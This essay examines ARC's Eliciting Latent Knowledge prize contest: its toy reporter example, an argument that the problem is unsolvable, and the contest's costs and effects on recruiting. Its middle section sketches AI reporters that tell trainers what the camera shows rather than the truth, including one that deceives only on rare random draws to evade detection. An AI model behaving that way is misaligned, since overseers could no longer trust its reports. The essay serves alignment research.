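A reporter with two numbers in it is enough to show the difficulty. Let $D$ be 1 if the diamond is really on the pedestal and 0 if it isn't, let $F$ be 1 if the footage shows a diamond, and let the reporter's answer be

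$$r=aD+bF.$$

In every labeled case $D$ and $F$ are equal, so every pair of weights with $a+b=1$ fits the data. The direct translator has $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the human simulator has $a=0$ and $b=1$. After a perfect theft, $D=0$ and $F=1$, so the reporter's answer is $b$, which the data don't determine. More data of the same kind won't help. An ordinary penalty on large weights, $a^2+b^2$, sets both weights to one half, so the reporter's answer about the theft is halfway between yes and no. To get the translator, the designer has to penalize $b$ in particular, and so has to know which of the two values records the footage.

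The entrant who had suggested picking out the honest reporter after training reached much the same conclusion. Large networks have far more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training data, so the good solutions form a long ridge instead of a single point. In the example, the ridge is the line $a+b=1$. The entrant thought the options were to use models too small to have such a ridge or to shorten the ridge with a prior, a built-in preference from the network's architecture or the statistics of its parameters. The entrant had seen good descriptions of the second approach but no solutions.

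Another commenter agreed that the reporter needs a prior about how the predictor's internal state relates to the facts people ask about. Nobody can supply this prior by hand, because the contest is about the worst case, in which people understand neither the internal state nor the complicated actions. The commenter suggested learning the prior from a small set of simple, readable cases and then imposing it on the reporter. But $D$ and $F$ agree in exactly those cases, so it isn't clear where the missing information would come from.

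### An argument that the problem is unsolvable

throwaway8238 went further and argued that nobody can solve the problem as stated. The argument reduces the vault to two facts: an observable one, whether the camera shows a diamond, and a secret one, whether somebody has tampered with the vault. Three AI systems then answer the question "Is the diamond safe?"

| Camera shows a diamond | Secret tampering | Honest AI | Imitator | AI that fools people occasionally |
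|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly always no |
| No | Yes or no | No | No | No |

Without access to the secret, a trainer can't tell the first two apart. The third AI is worse, because it draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gives the imitator's answer only when it draws 42. Even a trainer who knew the secret and tested 100 cases of hidden tampering would catch nothing in

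$$\left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^{100}\approx 37\%$$

of attempts. The commenter had made things easier for the trainer by forbidding the AI to tamper with what the camera shows, and the argument still went through.

throwaway8238 answers "No" for an arbitrary AI, but "Possibly, tell me more" for an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware. In throwaway8238's view, researchers should say what kind of AI they are defending against, because otherwise anyone can dismiss any solution. By that standard, several families of winning proposals had already relaxed the problem without saying so. Training a sequence of reporters, for example, assumes a lot about the AI's structure and how developers train it.

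## Did an open contest suit this kind of research?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted its contest to produce solutions, but also to help people learn the problem and understand ARC's builder-and-breaker method. It thought attempting the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". But according to Holden Karnofsky, the main aim was to find people to hire. ARC was then about a year old and had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

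The contest taught many people about the problem but produced few ideas that were new to ARC. How well it worked for recruiting is harder to judge.

### Karnofsky's case for entering

Karnofsky aimed his argument mainly at people who would never work at ARC. He thought that uncertainty about how hard alignment would be was holding up other work on AI risk. Plenty of money and talent was available, but it was hard to find anything useful to fund or do. He wanted more people to look closely at the research instead of leaving it to experts, much as someone might visit a charity before recommending it to donors. He also thought that people who recruit others into alignment research should have a decent idea of what the work involves.

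He thought ELK was unusually well suited to this. The field was so young that a beginner had little to read first, and an entrant only had to make one move in a game, with several worked examples to follow. He also thought the worst-case standard helped researchers avoid a common danger in alignment theory, spending years on insights that seem important but lead nowhere.

He expected most entrants to spend over half their time trying to understand the rules, and he didn't promise that anyone would enjoy the contest. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if recommending it turned out to be a horrible idea.

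When Karnofsky first described his progress, he had spent perhaps 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples on walks and rereading the parts relevant to his ideas. He didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize. He needed about as long again to produce the proposals that ARC judged worth $15,000.

Karnofsky wasn't excited about his proposals as substantive progress on alignment. He had wanted to understand the report well enough to nitpick it, and thought he had done so. ARC would still have paid him if he had been eligible, so a prize was better evidence that someone understood the problem than that they had made progress on it.

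### How much work went into the entries

One of the report's coauthors, evidently Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work at ARC, made a similar estimate. She thought that, starting from the published report, she would have needed about 10 hours of reading and asking questions to come up with a rough idea, and another 10 to turn it into an algorithm with a counterexample. She gave herself about a 50% chance of winning $5,000 for that work, or an expected $125 an hour before counting the chance of a larger prize.

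An ARC employee suggested that someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours would be a "pretty good fit" for the field. The employee put the equivalent at 2 to 8 hours for someone who had already thought about alignment a lot, and said many existing researchers could probably do it in less than one. The employee stressed that failing this test didn't mean someone was a poor fit, because plenty of good researchers might fail it. One experienced researcher took about five hours to get to know the report and one more to come up with the "hypothetical sensors" proposal and a counterexample to it.

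As a crude estimate, if each of the 197 proposals took 20 hours, entrants spent about 3,900 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work. ARC's $274,000 would then come to about $70 an hour. If the average was only 5 hours, the total falls to about 1,000 hours and the rate rises to about $280 an hour.

The people who posted their hours may not have been typical, so the true average could be outside that range. One person had two ideas after two hours of reading, while throwaway8238, who argued that the problem was unsolvable as stated, had wanted to see where 100 hours of thought would lead. Much of this time also went into learning the problem, which was inefficient as research, but ARC had said it wanted to support that learning.

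### Finding researchers

ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. An example was a machine-learning engineer with about seven years of experience and some exposure to AI safety, who had two ideas after two hours. The engineer found the ideas so easy to come up with that they suspected a misunderstanding, and they were uncomfortable submitting them for fear of wasting ARC's time. Another commenter urged them to go ahead, and someone from ARC confirmed that it wanted to see the ideas.

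A job advertisement might never have reached this engineer, or the software engineer with 15 years' experience who planned to take a day off to work on ELK. The contest let both test themselves without changing jobs.

It is less clear how many such people became researchers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results within weeks of the deadline and mentioned no hires, but that was too soon for many careers to have changed. The list of winners is also a poor guide to how many newcomers the contest found, because it includes Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, two of the four people ARC had thanked for discussions and comments when it published its report.

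The clearest account of the contest changing someone's career is about Tamera, who isn't on the list. A friend who had entered the contest and just moved to Berkeley invited her to come and work on ELK too. She got to know the people working on AI safety there and ended up moving to Berkeley to build her technical skills. By the time the entrant reviewed ARC's report, Tamera was a research resident at the AI company Anthropic, studying how to oversee models through the reasoning they write out. The entrant's best guess was that the contest had sped up Tamera's progress considerably.

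That is a friend's guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it concerns one person. But it suggests that counting prizewinners or ARC's own hires would miss some of the contest's effect. Tamera's career seems to have changed because the contest gave her a reason to visit, and she became a researcher at Anthropic rather than ARC.

### A shared problem

The same entrant described a subculture that grew up around ELK. In January and February 2022, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among people working on AI safety in Berkeley, who held weekend retreats about it and compared training strategies over meals. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

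For this entrant, most of the value came from watching the builder and breaker at work. As ARC had hoped, having to explain why a particular strategy might produce a human simulator taught them more about the difficulty of alignment than a general description would have.

Some people understood how the game worked but not what it was for. The entrant heard people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and what would remain if ARC solved it. Others wondered where the predictor came from, since a system that capable might already have overpowered humanity. Christiano later answered some of these questions in comments. The entrant thought ARC should have covered them in the report, because the contest was shaping how a new group of researchers approached the whole field.

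The entrant learned a great deal from ARC's method but was also unconvinced by its worst-case standard, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduced the chance of disaster.

Other reviewers were more positive. One considered ARC's report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and valued the concentrated attention on ELK for giving people a better sense of how fast such research moves. Another praised the report for attracting more engagement than almost any other technical work in the field, but admitted giving up after the first few pages.

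All of these reviewers belonged to the community they were describing, and none could know what would have happened in 2022 without the contest. The report came out before ARC offered any prizes and would have attracted readers anyway. The problem also reached people who never considered entering, such as through *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, published that summer, months after the contest closed.

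A shared problem also has a drawback. As the entrant in Berkeley acknowledged, people who discuss the same report over dinner are less likely to think independently. ARC was paying for ideas it hadn't considered, and the retreats where people learned about the problem may have made such ideas rarer.

A 2023 notice on the forum LessWrong recommended ARC's later work. Its writer wasn't aware of any of the contest's winning proposals that was both new and considered incredibly promising. This agrees with ARC's own account of the results.

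The counterexamples have remained useful for longer. About four years after the contest, a critic dismissed a new alignment proposal as mostly a rediscovery of the contest's starting point, and complained that it failed to address problems Christiano and his colleagues had already pointed out. Another commenter doubted that ELK's assumptions clearly hold for language models, so the critic may have been applying the counterexamples too broadly. Still, a list of known failures can help researchers avoid repeating them, even when nobody is close to a solution.

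### What the contest cost

The prize money is easier to measure than the time of ARC's two researchers, but their time may have mattered more because they were also the people trying to solve ELK. If evaluating a proposal took an hour, evaluating all 197 would have taken one person about five working weeks. ARC also had to answer emails, write up its counterexamples and reply to questions in public. One commenter on ARC's call for entries noticed that the number of comments had grown from 66 to more than a hundred since their last visit.

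Feedback was uneven because there was so little time per entrant. Viteri revised his entry after Xu emailed him specific requests, and Karnofsky received comments on a batch of rough ideas. throwaway8238 got a short reply about the entry's description of reading the report, but no feedback on its argument and no answer to a follow-up message.

throwaway8238 then posted the whole entry on LessWrong and asked whether it was "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused for anyone to point to a mistake. How, throwaway8238 asked, does an outsider find out? Readers gave the criticism that ARC hadn't. One thought the entry had simplified the vault so far that it left no structure from which an AI could learn to extrapolate. Another compared the silence to a rejection after a few job interviews, which says little about whether the candidate is any good. throwaway8238 agreed, and didn't blame ARC, which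 had promised feedback only if it had time.

ARC kept its promise, but the lack of feedback still worked against its purpose. People who misunderstood the problem had the most to learn from an explanation, and a contest gives judges little reason to spend time on the weakest entries. The published counterexamples partly made up for this, because entrants could look for the family their idea belonged to. Entrants behind the roughly 20 proposals that ARC's account didn't cover could not do this.

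ARC also left most of the proposals unpublished. After the first round, it had said it would release summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples. It did so for the main families but left entrants to post the full versions themselves. David Dalrymple, commenting on the first-round results, had looked forward to publication so that everyone could build on each other's ideas. Some entrants posted their proposals. One, after hearing from ARC that their entry hadn't won, described it in the comments in case it gave somebody else a better idea.

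ARC's summaries grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeated them, so they record why an idea failed better than they record anything else about it. If a proposal had an interesting trick but also a fatal weakness, readers mainly see the weakness, unless its author published the proposal separately. ARC had permission to release more of the entries, but preparing them would have taken even more of its time.

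ARC's decision not to correct its judging mistakes had a similar cause. A mistake could deprive an entrant of a few thousand dollars, but it could also mislead people who were using the result to decide whether they belonged in the field. One contestant, throwaway8238, had entered partly to find out whether to consider changing careers. ARC warned entrants not to read too much into missing a prize, but that may not have reassured a newcomer with no other feedback.

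### Other alignment prizes

Christiano had helped run an earlier open contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which invited good work on any part of alignment. Its first round went so well that the organizers raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success and reported more entries than they had hoped for. By the fourth round, though, the number of entries had fallen to 10.

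When the prize ended, one of the organizers blamed the decline on a lack of money and prestige, and on the novelty wearing off. Ten times as much money might have helped, but the organizer expected it to attract mostly bad entries. Continuing the contest would mainly have taken time.

Several people said they had considered entering but saw little point in competing because the winning entries looked so polished. Many winners also seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. But one winner in the third round had developed an idea in their spare time, at 5 to 10 hours a week, while studying and doing research in another field. Another person thought that without the prize they would probably have written up their research agenda later or not at all. The organizer came to think that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to bring people in, because beginners need gradual rewards.

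Every proposal that met ARC's standard earned a prize, so entrants competed against the breaker rather than each other. A strong entry from an established researcher didn't reduce a beginner's chance of winning, except when ARC posted a new counterexample that later entries had to handle. ARC also gave $1,000 honorable mentions to some entrants who fell short. The contest lasted only two months, so ARC never had to keep people interested through a third or fourth round.

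AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, had much the same aims as ARC but said even more plainly that it was mainly for newcomers. It ran two contests. One was on how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on how to ensure that people can shut down a powerful AI system that might resist. The organizers offered up to $100,000 but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000, and they extended the deadline to May 2023.

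These contests required less of a beginner at the start, because the first submission was only 500 words long. The organizers intended it to lead to direct feedback in many cases. A reader told Akash, one of the organizers, that the website obscured this advantage and made the project look like a short essay contest. A short first submission that got a reply might have suited throwaway8238 better than a long entry that got none.

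But entrants had less to measure their ideas against. For the shutdown problem, they had to explain how a proposal dealt with the challenges in an earlier paper, which were somewhat like ARC's list of counterexamples. The other contest had no obvious equivalent, and the organizers offered to pay people to define the problems more clearly. The organizers were unsure how useful the contests would be, and thought that at worst the contests could confuse and distract people.

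Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, avoided part of the difficulty in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest by asking for considerations that could change its own views about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions. A funder can tell whether an essay has changed the funder's views, even if nobody can yet tell whether the essay is right. ARC couldn't use that approach, because whether a training strategy works doesn't depend on what the judges think.

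### Judging without a test

A prize can go to the best work received by a deadline or to whoever reaches a set goal. The first kind allows a vague goal but may pay for work that solves nothing. The second kind pays only for success and can run for decades, but its goal must be precise enough for everyone to agree when someone has reached it. The Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics work this way because mathematicians can check a proof.

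In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, considered whether a prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more could work for alignment research. Someone who wasn't an alignment specialist spent about 16 hours on the study. It concluded that such a prize would need a question whose solver could clearly show they had solved it, and that the judging would have to look legitimate to outsiders. The study credited the point about judging to Xu, who thought entrants should know what a winning proposal requires, and that the approval of five alignment researchers wouldn't be enough.

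ARC's own contest only partly met that standard. Entrants had nine written features to design against, far more guidance than "convince the judges". But ARC decided whether a counterexample needed a substantive new assumption. After reading enough of the report's examples, throwaway8238 lost track of which assumptions entrants could make, and the self-contained statement of the problem didn't settle which ones were allowed.

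The contest was workable because a failure is much easier to demonstrate than a success. If a breaker describes a robber who tampers with the camera first, an entrant can see why the proposal fails without having to trust ARC's opinion. If the breaker finds no such story, the strategy may work, or two researchers with limited time may not have thought of the right story yet. ARC could therefore award $5,000 for a good move with reasonable confidence, but it would have had trouble showing outsiders that someone deserved a prize for solving ELK.

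The money might also have bought more research if spent on salaries. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a salary buys close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of attention that might not lead to lasting interest. It estimated that a reasonably successful $100 million prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, at around $570 an hour. That hourly rate is far higher than ARC's on either of the rough estimates above, but Rethink Priorities reached it by assuming that the prize would be one-fortieth as attractive as the Millennium problems. It acknowledged that the comparison was doubtful, partly because those problems carry so much prestige among mathematicians.

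Paying researchers a salary seems a better way to solve ELK than running a contest, because few people could match ARC's nine months of work on the problem in two months of evenings and weekends. But ARC had to decide whom to pay, in a field with few experts and hardly any relevant qualifications. A contest let it see how strangers reasoned about its actual problem before it offered anyone a job. The many failed proposals were useful for this too, provided that somebody at ARC had time to read them closely.
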